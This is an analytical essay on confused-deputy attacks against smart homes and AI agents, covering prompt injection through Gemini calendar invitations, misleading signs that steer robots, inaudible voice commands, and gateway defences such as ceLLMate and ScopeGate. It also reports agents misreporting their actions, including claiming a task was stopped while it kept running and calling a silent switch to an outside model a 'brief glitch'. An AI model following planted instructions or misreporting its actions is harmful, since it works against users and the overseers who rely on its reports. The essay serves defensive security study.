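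The researchers added it to Home Assistant, an open-source platform, and derived 1,023 policies for the "home" value alone, to suit houses with different devices. In ten everyday scenarios in an apartment, it blocked no legitimate changes. It increased processing times by about 10 to 12%.

HomeEndorser checks every request made through the platform to change a protected value, whichever cloud sends it. It acts as a small gateway around the value instead of the camera, so it stops the burglar without examining the other routes. But it cannot help if the camera maker's cloud keeps its own record of who is home. The front-door policy might also accept a false "home" if the lodger came in for a minute and left again. HomeEndorser also assumes that the devices report correctly, although an attacker may be able to send false signals to a sensor.

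### Rules that trigger other rules

One automation rule can set off another, so an attacker may need access to only a few unimportant devices. Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019), in *SAFECHAIN*, give an example in which the attacker controls a car's location sensor and an outdoor lightbulb. The homeowner has sensible-looking rules that are meant to record everyone who enters or leaves:

- When the car is near home, turn on the outdoor light and the camera.
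- When the camera turns on, unlock the door.
- When the outdoor light turns off, turn off the camera.

The attacker first reports that the car is near home, which turns on the camera and unlocks the door. The attacker then reports that the light is off, which turns off the camera. The door is now unlocked and nothing is recording, although the attacker had no access to the lock or the camera.

These chains can also begin with an email. In 2018, Hsu and colleagues studied public rules on IFTTT, a service that connects devices and online accounts. They found one rule that turned emails into calendar events and another that made recurring payments based on calendar events. If someone used both, a stranger could get paid by sending them a suitably worded email, with no language model involved.

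The SafeChain system searches for such chains in advance. It represents the home's state as the current value of every device, treats each rule as a possible move from one state to another, and lets the attacker's devices change value at any time. It then checks whether the home can reach a dangerous state, such as an unlocked door with the camera off, that it could not reach if every device worked properly.

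The search is difficult because a home with *n* on/off devices has 2ⁿ possible states. One real home in the study had 85 devices, which would give about 4 × 10²⁵ states even if each had only two settings. SafeChain skips redundant checks and can examine 300 rules in under a second. The same search can take more than 15 minutes if it includes those checks.

Checking rules for unsafe chains is practical for a single service that has all the rules. In the household, the hub might have some of them, the camera maker's cloud others, and the voice assistant a few more. Each service could find its own rules safe and still be unable to detect an unsafe chain that runs through all three. The missing gateway matters here because no component has all the information the check requires.

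### Locks that keep their own rules

All six routes meet at the camera, so a designer might let the device decide. Many smart locks already do this because residents need to get in during an internet outage. To save power, some locks also have no internet connection of their own and rely on the user's phone to carry messages between the lock and its maker's cloud.

*Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) covers ten products, mostly locks, that use a phone as their gateway. The owner cannot rely on the phone to refuse requests, because it may belong to a guest, who can modify the app.

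The cloud and the lock both store rules about access, but not the same ones:

Cloud: (identity, login method, role, permissions, who invited whom)

Lock: (credential, attributes of that credential)

When a guest first uses a Kwikset lock, for example, the lock sends the guest's phone a random string, and the phone forwards it to the cloud. If the guest is on the owner's list, the cloud signs the string. The phone sends the signature to the lock, which then accepts the phone. The cloud has the guest's name and the owner's reasons for letting the guest in, but a lock may store only the credential and a few attributes.

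Information that matters for security can disappear in this translation. Zhou and colleagues found serious flaws in all ten products. Some let temporary guests keep their access permanently, share it with others, or gain extra powers. Earlier attacks of this sort worked only while the guest could stop the lock from receiving updated rules. In the new attacks, a guest could keep access even after the owner had cancelled it and the lock had received the update, so the lodger might still be able to open the door after moving out.

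Seven of the makers acknowledged the flaws, and four had issued fixes by publication. Zhou and colleagues also designed a way to synchronise the two sets of rules without trusting the phone. Their findings are good evidence that dividing a decision between components makes mistakes more likely, but not that manufacturers should move the whole decision to the cloud. A lock that always needed authorisation from the cloud would shut residents out whenever the connection failed.

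### A central service that opened thousands of homes

A central service can also fail, as happened with the drone maker DJI's Romo robot vacuums, which have cameras and microphones. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he worked out how it communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned the vacuum.

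The servers treated one man as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that drew partly on Popular Science. He could watch live video, turn on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site, instead of exploiting it.

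DroneXL (2026) explains the error. The vacuums and the app exchanged messages through a *broker*, a central program that uses a protocol called MQTT. Each vacuum publishes its messages under named topics, and a client receives the topics it subscribes to. When a client *c* asks for a topic *t*, a broker should check two things:

1. *c* is a registered client.
2. *c* may read *t*.

DJI's broker authenticated clients but didn't check which topics each one was allowed to read, so a client could subscribe to every topic at once. Azdoufal's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI had encrypted the connections, but that didn't help because the broker itself delivered the messages to the wrong person.

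DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* confirms a "backend validation issue" and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. The company told Popular Science that it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). According to DroneXL, the first update had not reached all the servers, and at least one other flaw was still unfixed on 17 February.

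Independent certification had not prevented the problem. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists two security certificates that the Romo obtained in 2025, including the highest rating from the testing company UL Solutions.

The case only just counts as a confused deputy. The broker used its access to the cameras on behalf of someone who lacked that access, but Azdoufal didn't have to mislead it, because it never checked his request against his permissions. Still, the case is a strong counterexample to the idea that a central service is enough. One missing check exposed thousands of homes in many countries, while a flaw in one household's hub would have exposed only that home. But central control also made the repair easier, since DJI could update its servers without involving owners. The smart lock makers had to fix their products separately, and some had not done so when the study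 appeared.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Language models are becoming a new kind of hub. Google's Gemini can read a user's mail and calendar and control devices through Google Home. Its orchestrator assigns each step of a request to an agent for the relevant service. The orchestrator receives much more information than an ordinary hub, including the text that may have prompted a command.

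For Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, the question was whether a stranger could exploit this. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. A typical attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email or a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about recent mail or upcoming meetings.
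3. Gemini reads the title, and the instructions become part of the conversation.
4. Gemini follows them, using the user's permissions.

The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. They opened the windows in an apartment and turned on its boiler. Other attacks deleted calendar events, stole emails, and started a Zoom video call that showed the user to the attacker. The Zoom attack went beyond Gemini's own services because Gemini could open other apps on the phone.

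The user in the Tymshare case had an account on the computer, the three SmartThings attacks with forged or overheard events needed a hostile app in the victim's home, and the burglar in HomeEndorser needed a stolen token. The Gemini attacks required only an email address and a user who asked an ordinary question.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. This is a measure of risk, not of how often attacks succeed. They adapted a method from car security, which combines an attack's worst effect with a score for how practical it is. On their scale, turning on a boiler is a moderate danger, opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in, and live video of the user is critical. The practicality score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. Suppose an attack needs only a laptop (3) and no expertise (3), works at any time (3), requires the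 victim's email address (2), takes less than a day to prepare (3), and depends on a common question from the user (2). Its score is

(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.7

which counts as "very likely". The scale therefore measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It would give the same score to an attack that works every time and one that works once in ten attempts.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its response, Google called their techniques "theoretical", which seems odd because the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its released products. Google also said it had made fixing the problems a high priority. It added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and detectors for planted instructions. Google says it validated these defences in internal tests and gave them to all users before the study came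 out. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

Of the three defences, confirmation is the most relevant to windows and boilers, because a link filter doesn't stop commands to devices and a person at home knows whether she wants a window open. But in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so the wording and frequency of Google's confirmation requests also matter.

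Gemini is both a deputy and a central point, so Google could improve the defences for every user at once, as DJI did with its servers. The orchestrator also receives both the invitation and the user's question, so its software could in principle record that a stranger's text came before the command to the windows. Neither the light-switch company's cloud nor the hub could do this alone, because neither receives the whole sequence. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't use this advantage unless the confirmation question mentions the invitation.

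### Agents that run on home hardware

Some people run agents on their own computers to keep household data away from large companies. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the security of one such system, which they used every day. One of its three agents ran on a Mac mini and coordinated the other two. Those ran on an Android phone and on a small computer that controlled lights, switches, a camera and other devices through Home Assistant.

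The agents communicated through an MQTT broker on the Mac mini, the same kind of program that failed at DJI. Every message between them passed through it, but it didn't check who had written a message or whether that sender could give the command. When the agents behaved normally, all 100 commands that the researchers examined had complete records of the sender, time and action. The researchers then sent four kinds of hostile message:

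- a command with no sender
- a command with another agent's name on it
- an old command, sent again
- a command sent directly to a channel reserved for safety functions

The broker accepted all four, and it isn't a gateway because it refuses nothing. An attacker would first have to get onto the home's private network, for example with a stolen phone or a malicious add-on for one of the agents. They could then have Home Assistant operate a device in the name of any agent.

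Because all the messages pass through one place, though, a monitor could react quickly. Messages took about 23 milliseconds to travel from the Mac mini to the phone and back, and a door lock needs about 500 milliseconds to move, so a monitor could detect a bad command before the door opened. It could not do so before a fast electronic switch had changed. Zhan and colleagues didn't build such a monitor, and one would miss commands that a hostile program sent straight to an agent without copying them to the monitoring channel.

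Gaps were longer when the network failed. After the researchers turned off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect by cable. Until then, its agent could neither receive commands nor report what it had done. Reconnecting to the broker took only about 9 milliseconds, so a better broker would hardly shorten the gap.

Keeping data at home was less reliable than it appeared. In a ten-minute session with 280 messages, sensor readings and light commands, none of that traffic left the home, but the agents' requests to their language models went to outside companies. The researchers then gave the phone's agent more sensor data than its usual model could handle. The agent's software switched to a different company's model and sent the data there without informing anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the messages at the broker looked normal. An attacker could cause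 the same switch by sending too much data.

Zhan and colleagues show that a careful model is no protection if another program can send commands under the model's name. They also conclude that where agents run and how they communicate matters more for security than the model or its instructions, but their measurements can't support that comparison because the study left out prompt injection. They also tested only one home network.

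They recommend that every agent sign its messages with its own key, and that the broker reject repeated messages and limit which agents may use which channels. DJI's broker lacked the last of these measures. Together, the three measures would stop a hostile program on the home network from posing as the owner's assistant. Like tokens that name the user and the agent, they wouldn't stop the stranger's email, because the assistant's signature would be genuine.

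## Whether a sensor's readings can be trusted

A valid signature on a command shows which device sent it, but not what prompted the device to send it. Suppose the household's smart speaker has a voice assistant that can unlock the front door. If its microphone picks up "unlock the front door", the speaker sends the hub a validly signed command, whether the words came from the owner, a television, or a stranger shouting through the letterbox. The hub could check every command to the lock and still let this one through.

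### How a sound becomes a command

A sensor turns light, sound, motion or heat into numbers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, describe four main parts:

1. A *transducer* responds to the physical event and produces a weak electrical signal. In a microphone, a thin membrane moves with the air pressure.
2. An amplifier strengthens the signal.
3. A filter removes noise.
4. A converter turns the signal into numbers.

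A controller, such as a thermostat or a voice assistant, acts on a sensor's readings using its own authority over the heating or a door lock.

Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, write the transducer's output during an attack as

output = *k* × *f*(*S* + *S*′)

where *S* is the genuine input and *S*′ is whatever the attacker adds. The function *f* and the constant *k* describe how the sensor responds. The two inputs have already merged when the sensor measures them, so the controller receives one value that doesn't show who caused it. Barua and Al Faruque write that controllers "blindly believe" their sensors.

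*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) explains that cryptography can protect a sensor's readings after they are converted to digital form, but nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. The paper also distinguishes heating a temperature sensor with a flame, which produces an accurate reading, from disturbing its wiring with radio waves, which can produce a reading of heat that never existed. Wang and colleagues add that someone could tamper with a sensor before delivery.

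### Confused or merely deceived?

The case of the stranger at the letterbox fits Gallo's formal definition of a confused deputy. The stranger isn't allowed to unlock the door, but the assistant is, and it does so because the stranger asks. The stranger also chose the door, which satisfies the refined definition. Neither definition requires the request to travel over a network.

Suppose an automation rule opens the windows when the house gets hot, and the stranger warms the temperature sensor. The windows open, but the stranger has made no request and named no window. In ordinary language, this is deception. It would still fail the test in the 2016 proof about capabilities, because the stranger changed the outcome and could not have opened the windows directly. In that proof's terms, as summarised in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), the shout designates the door explicitly,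 while warming the sensor designates the windows only implicitly.

The narrow definition used by Siu and colleagues covers neither case, because it requires an authenticated user who lacks permission. A stranger outside the house hasn't logged in. If the assistant mistakes the stranger's voice for the owner's, the request appears to come from someone who has permission to unlock the door.

An assistant that receives a spoken command has to check who gave it and what that person is allowed to do. Checking permissions doesn't show whether a temperature reading is true, so a controller that relies on the reading has to verify it another way.

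*Your Voice Assistant is Mine* (Diao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the clearest example of this kind of confused deputy. It describes an Android app with no permissions that brought Google's voice search to the foreground and played recorded commands through the phone's speaker. Voice search carried out the commands, so the app could forge text messages and emails, and could dial numbers even while the phone was locked. Android's gateway worked as designed, because voice search was allowed to use the microphone. But the app's commands reached voice search as sound, which the operating system could not trace back to the app. The attack breaks one of the conditions EnTrust depends on, that apps cannot fake the user's input.

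### Commands that nobody can hear

An owner in the same room could have heard those commands. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, removed that safeguard by sending commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. Microphones should not pick it up, but their circuits distort it in a way that can leave an ordinary voice command in the signal.

The researchers tested 16 types of device and seven speech recognition systems. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The attack worked on nearly every device, though often only at very short range. With office noise in the background, an Apple Watch carried out the command "turn on airplane mode" every time. With street noise, it did so 30% of the time, although it still responded to its wake words, "Hey Siri", 90% of the time. *Inaudible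 Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes a parallel experiment in which the attack worked every time on an Android phone from 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo from 2 metres.

Attacks using light work from much further away. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that microphones respond to a laser beam of varying brightness as if it were sound. They tested 17 devices and counted an attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised each of four commands three times in a row. Some smart speakers responded to a beam no stronger than an ordinary laser pointer's, but phones needed a stronger one.

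| Method | Device | Distance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Audi Q3 | 10 cm | 55 dB background noise |
| Ultrasound | Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 55 dB background noise |
| Ultrasound | iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 55 dB background noise |
| Laser | Two Android phones | 5 m | corridor, stronger beam |
| Laser | iPhone XR | 10 m | corridor, stronger beam |
| Laser | Google Home | 75 m | between two buildings, at night |
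| Laser | Google Home | 110 m | corridor |

The corridor was only 110 metres long, so the maximum range may be greater. In the test between buildings, the beam travelled from a tower through a closed double-glazed window to a speaker on a fourth-floor window sill.

A laser needs a clear line of sight and careful aim, so a phone in someone's hand is a difficult target. Ultrasound needs less precise aim but fades quickly, although Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list a 2019 experiment that reached almost 20 metres. They also note that researchers had openly carried out attacks of this general kind only in laboratories. The tested products date from 2019 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of what is physically possible than of how a speaker sold today would respond.

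### Signs that steer robots

Ultrasound and laser attacks both make a microphone register speech that nobody in the room uttered. A camera's accurate image can also mislead a machine if its model reads text. The University of California, Santa Cruz announced experiments on this danger in January 2026, and *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes them in full. The researchers placed printed or simulated signs where a robot's camera would see them and measured how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

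In the three main tasks, a drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a car waited while pedestrians crossed in front of it, and a drone searched for a particular police car. The drone tests used simulated scenes, and the driving test used photographs of real streets. The headline success rates were 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for the search, though UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1% for landing.

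An attacker rarely knows exactly what the camera will see, so results on images the researchers did not use to design the signs are more informative. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Search | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

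InternVL2.5, a smaller model, made the dangerous driving choice a third of the time without any sign, and the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made few mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability.

In a separate simulated flight, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered roof, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

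The test on a real vehicle used a small robotic car in a university building, with a second robot blocking its way. The correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with one beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively. In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a suggestion that moving was safe.

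A sign can be both a request and a false claim. "Proceed onward" names an action, as a spoken command does, while "Safe to land" only describes a roof falsely and leaves the drone to decide whether to land there.

Both models are several generations old by late 2026, and newer ones resist planted text much better in emails and web pages. That resistance may not carry over to signs, because a car can't treat all outside text as data. It has to obey a road worker who holds up a "stop" sign, even though nobody has registered that worker as a user. A household can list the people whose commands count, but Burbano and colleagues point out that no such list exists for a public street or a disaster zone. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. They propose filters and further training, but test neither.

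### Comparing sensors

A person's voice reaches all the microphones in a smart speaker, whereas a narrow laser beam reaches only one. Sugawara and colleagues therefore suggest that speakers ignore any command that only one microphone receives. None of the devices they tested did this. The check would make an attack harder but not impossible, because a wider beam could reach several microphones at once.

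The speaker can make this comparison by itself, but to compare its microphones with a motion sensor in the hall, it would need a hub that receives both readings. HomeEndorser similarly needed readings from several devices to check whether anyone was home. Even then, the method can fail, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe an attack that fooled a standard technique for combining motion sensors. A later technique detected such attacks by checking whether a gyroscope and a magnetometer agreed in the way physics requires. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen found that most proposed defences against false signals had received little practical testing.

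Better hardware is more promising for the two attacks on microphones. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted ultrasound well. It woke only at 2 centimetres and did not carry out the spoken command. A cover that blocks light but lets sound pass should stop lasers. Zhang and colleagues also trained software to recognise ultrasonic commands from their distortion, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly. Only seven of those were attacks, so the software could still miss about a third of all attacks.

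One defence switches the sensor off and on many times during each measurement, in a secret pattern. Any signal that arrives while the sensor is off must be interference. An attacker who doesn't know a pattern of *n* random bits has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of guessing it, or about one in a thousand for ten bits. This defence can detect radio interference with the sensor's wiring, but not an attack that uses a real flame. Similarly, testing whether a sound is real won't stop a stranger from shouting a command, and using multiple cameras won't help against a misleading sign, since they would all capture the same words.

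### Checking the voice and asking for confirmation

Speaker recognition checks who is talking, which is more relevant, but the products that Sugawara and colleagues tested used it sparingly. On smart speakers it was off by default. When switched on, it stopped unknown voices from buying things but still let them unlock doors. Phones checked only the wake words, so a command in a different voice could follow them. For each of the four phones and tablets, at least one of 18 synthetic voices passed as the owner's.

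The speaker or its cloud service has to make such a check, because the lock receives the command without the voice. The voice assistant can therefore check spoken commands before they reach the lock, but not commands from an app or an automation rule.

Some assistants also ask for a PIN before a sensitive action. Amazon's Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before it required the user's phone. Google Assistant left such rules to each device's maker, and one popular smart lock set no limit. A program opened that lock by speaking one PIN after another, which took at most 36 hours to cover every four-digit PIN. One garage door opener required no PIN. If the lock itself limited wrong attempts, the limit would apply no matter how the code was entered.

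Sugawara and colleagues also suggest that the assistant ask a simple random question before it acts. An attacker behind a closed window can't answer a question they can't hear. Someone in the room could still answer it, though, and the extra step may annoy the owner. Sending the question to her phone would also exclude people in the room, but it requires a service that connects the speaker, the phone and the lock.

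### Limits that no command can exceed

The most convincing results in the laser study came from two cars. The researchers linked a Tesla to a voice assistant and could unlock the car by voice, but they could not start it unless the key was nearby. With a Ford, they could open the doors and start the engine, but the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted out of "Park". In both cases a thief could have emptied the car but not driven it away.

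These limits worked regardless of how convincing the command was or how it arrived. Each car enforced them without a central service or information about who had spoken. The Tesla's rule relied on a physical fact that the voice channel could not supply, and the Ford applied its rule at the moment of danger instead of once at the start. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a check before a robot acts is not enough, because the same movement can be safe in one position and dangerous in another. In the corridor test, a separate distance sensor that cut the motor before a collision could have made the sign's instruction harmless, though Burbano and colleagues did not try this.

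A rule that depends on the situation needs sensors of its own, and their readings may not be trustworthy either. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a lock or motor should also set its policy, and that a guard at the device should check each request against the recorded state of the home. The design assumes that nobody can falsify the sensors. It also relies on a message broker to identify the sender, so even a guard at the device partly depends on a central component. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen recommend a safe default when a device can't trust a reading, but the safe default for a front door isn't obvious, because a door that stays locked keeps burglars out but may also trap people in a fire.

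The owner could have her lock refuse any remote command unless her key was close to the door. This would prevent a stranger from unlocking the door with a shout, laser beam or email while she was out. It would fail at night if she left her keys in the hall, and she could no longer unlock the door from work to let her sister in. A similar limit wouldn't work for the door camera, because she bought it to watch the door when she isn't there.

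## Whether an agent's actions can be checked at one point

Without a built-in limit that suits the door camera, the household needs a check on each command. The obvious place to check the assistant's commands is between the language model and its tools, where other software acts on what the model writes. If everything an agent did passed through that point, a gateway there could protect the household much as the operating system protects a phone.

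### Five routes out of an agent

Unlike a phone app requesting a photo, an agent can often do the same thing in several ways, and a check on each one receives different information.

| Route | What a check receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An online service's programming interface | a named operation and its values | a second login to the same service |
| Browser | clicks and keystrokes | what a click will do |
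| Shell, where the agent types commands to the computer | the text of a command | other programs that the command starts |
| MCP server | a tool's name and values | what the server does with its own credentials |
| Another agent | a request in ordinary language | permissions the other agent already has |

On a phone, apps can't reach the sensors directly or fake the user's input, and every message between apps passes through the operating system. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, agents that write software on a developer's own computer, and found that similar conditions fail there. Individual tools did the checking, so the shell could make a change that the file tool had refused. All three products accepted a forged record in a saved conversation as a message from the user, which is like an app faking a tap.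 Sub-agents also inherited the permissions of the agent that started them.

Even stopping an agent was unreliable. A task's number identified a wrapper around the running program, so an agent could report that it had stopped a task while the program kept running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related failure, in which sub-agents keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor.

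Li and colleagues also compared agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Agents had a full equivalent for 11 and lacked 65, most of which were protections. The experiments tested whether barriers existed, not how often attackers got past them, and covered only programming agents. A household assistant needs neither a shell nor a browser, so its designer can leave both out. Many developers also run agents in a sandbox, which restricts what the whole agent can reach but doesn't separate the user's request from a stranger's text inside the agent.

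### Three obstacles to a gateway

A designer who closed the extra routes would still have to decide what the remaining check should do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this decision is harder for agents than for phones.

The *trusted computing base* is the part of a system that has to work correctly for the rest to be secure. On a phone it consists of ordinary hardware and software, which behaves predictably, but in many agents it includes the language model. Even if the model refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a rule.

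Second, the right policy changes with each task. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for sharing code and tracking faults. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything on the site. But it has now read text from strangers, so a model that used the whole conversation to choose the new permissions might follow instructions in that text. Clearing the conversation first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

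Agents have no layer at which the meaning of an action is clear. Android apps request a photo or a location, and the operating system can enforce rules about photos and locations. By contrast, an agent turns a sentence directly into commands or clicks. A rule about clicks breaks easily, and a rule about the user's intentions may be impossible to enforce.

The first obstacle arises when the guard is a model, so a gateway made of ordinary code avoids it. The other two remain even if the code is perfect, because somebody still has to give it the right rules and a request it can interpret.

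### Checking web requests instead of clicks

The third obstacle is clearest in browser agents. Suppose the owner wants an agent to shop on Amazon but spend no more than $50. A rule about clicks would have to allow or forbid a position on the screen, such as (246, 1023). That position might contain an order button on one page and a photograph on another, and the button's position can change with the size of the screen.

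Restricting the browser tool also works poorly. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent blocked from going directly to a particular site could still search for it on DuckDuckGo and click on the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, is an extension for the Chrome browser that checks web requests. Whatever the agent clicks, an order reaches Amazon only when the browser sends a request to Amazon's servers, and that request has a recognisable form. The system works like this:

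1. A website publishes an *agent sitemap*, which gives each kind of request a name, such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder".
2. The website's developers, or others whom the user trusts, write rules for these actions. One rule might allow an order if its total is below a limit.
3. A language model reads the user's task, selects the narrowest rules that cover it, and fills in values such as the $50 limit. It doesn't read any web pages at this stage, so planted text can't influence the choice.
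4. The user confirms the rules, which then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
5. The extension compares each request with the rules and blocks those they don't allow.

The request that places an Amazon order doesn't include the total, so to enforce the spending limit, ceLLMate has to read the total from the checkout page and make sure the page is up to date. An agent could also get around the limit by placing two orders of $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count orders and allow only one.

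In tests, three models selected the correct rules for 94 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. For shopping tasks that also required a value, they got both the rules and the value right in 81 to 97% of cases. Some errors gave the agent more permission than it needed, but the user can correct them in step 4.

Meng and colleagues considered the available attacks too weak to test ceLLMate's blocking seriously, so they wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, for example by deleting a project or giving an attacker access to it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It increased page load times by about 7 to 15%.

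Every script attempted something the rules forbade, so the result shows that ceLLMate enforces its rules, but not that the rules are sufficient. If an agent is allowed to comment on an issue, ceLLMate doesn't check what the comment contains. It also doesn't check WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. Its protection depends on websites describing their requests accurately, and Meng and colleagues had to write GitLab's sitemap themselves. They also assume that the agent can't leave the web page to open local files or change the browser's settings. Within these limits, ceLLMate is a convincing gateway for one of the five routes.

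### How often a missing check was to blame

If the lack of a single gateway were agents' main weakness, most successful attacks should have exploited it. Christodorescu and colleagues examine 11 attacks on real products and mark which security principle or principles each one violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Information goes only where it is allowed to go | 11 |
| Each component has only the permissions it needs | 6 |
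| Every request passes a check (complete mediation) | 3 |
| Attackers can't alter the trusted components | 2 |
| The design allows for human mistakes | 2 |

In the first of the three mediation failures, Microsoft's Copilot followed instructions in a message, searched for private data and hid it in a link. In the second, a file uploaded to DeepSeek led the model to produce code that ran in the user's browser and stole a login token. The third affected programs that display a model's answers in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. Hidden control codes in an answer could change the clipboard or send data out. In the DeepSeek and terminal attacks, the model's answer caused the harm directly, so a gateway that checked only tool calls would have missed it.

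The written analysis also gives incomplete mediation as a cause of a fourth attack, in which a planted support ticket made the programming tool Cursor leak secrets. The table doesn't mark that cause for this attack, so the count is three or four of 11.

A check can work as designed and still fail because its designers wrongly classed a command as safe. This happened in an attack on Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and the lookup can carry that name to a server the attacker controls. Planted instructions got Claude Code to put a secret in the name.

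These figures don't measure how common each failure is, because the researchers chose the attacks, and Johann Rehberger, one of the researchers, had discovered most of them. The principles also overlap, and the first is broad enough to cover almost any theft of data. Still, the cases suggest that a gateway would need to track which tools an agent uses and also, as CaMeL does, where information comes from and goes. The later version of the analysis, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, adds that blocking an agent's direct connections isn't enough if a shared service will make outside requests for the agent.

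### What agent software checks by default

Much agent software does have one place through which tool calls pass. Mellafe Zuvic examined what three popular packages check there. He distinguishes *capability gating*, which decides which tools an agent has, from *per-call authorization*, which decides whether this particular call, with these values, is allowed for this principal. ("Capability" here just means an ability, not an unforgeable reference.)

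| Software | What it checks by default |
|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the tool exists and, in common cases, the values have the right format |
| LlamaIndex | the tool exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit, for payments | the action is on a fixed list and within the limits of the Stripe key |

None of them checks by default whether the values themselves are allowed. If an agent can issue refunds, for example, the software doesn't check whether this customer should receive this amount. Developers can add such a check or require a person's approval. An agent becomes a confused deputy only if a developer gives it tools with real consequences and relies on the defaults.

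The audit covers particular versions of publicly available code. Stripe's own servers might make further checks, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products.

A demonstration of the problem used a mock payment system. A fixed tool call, used in place of a misled model's output, changed the account that receives a shop's earnings to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain executed the call through its normal process. The account number had the right format, and nothing checked it against the shop's real account.

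### How readily models attempt such calls

The missing check matters less if models rarely attempt unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic therefore reports a comparison of 27 models in which planted text presented a harmful action as necessary for the user's task.

| Group | Models | Average share of trials with an unauthorized attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models, suited to large volumes of work | 12 | 60.3% |
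| Flagship models | 15 | 18.9% |

GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the attempt every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagship models also had high rates, so price doesn't reliably predict how often a particular model will make the attempt. The wording of the attack had a large effect. A crude instruction worked on GLM-4.7 in 28% of trials, but one that appeared to be part of the task worked every time. The same change raised the rate for Mistral Large from 3% to 46%.

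These attempts took place in a test environment, where no real money or secrets could leave, so they don't show how often attacks on working products succeed. The division by price rests on Mellafe Zuvic's inference about which models companies would use for routine work, and the averages have no confidence intervals. But the comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a flagship model's results apply to a product that runs on a cheaper one.

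### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that runs between the model and the tools. It compares each call with a policy that a person has written, and applies these checks in order:

1. **Scope:** Is this tool in the policy?
2. **Authorization:** Is each restricted value, such as an account number, on the list of allowed values?
3. **Money:** If the call moves money, is the amount a real, finite number between zero and the limit?
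4. **Idempotency:** If the tool requires a key that identifies one intended action, so that a repeated call doesn't count twice, has trusted software supplied the key?
5. **Default deny:** Has the call passed every check without an error? If not, refuse it.

In the demonstration, ScopeGate rejected the changed account at the second check because the policy listed only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The planted text could change the account in the model's call but not the policy's list.

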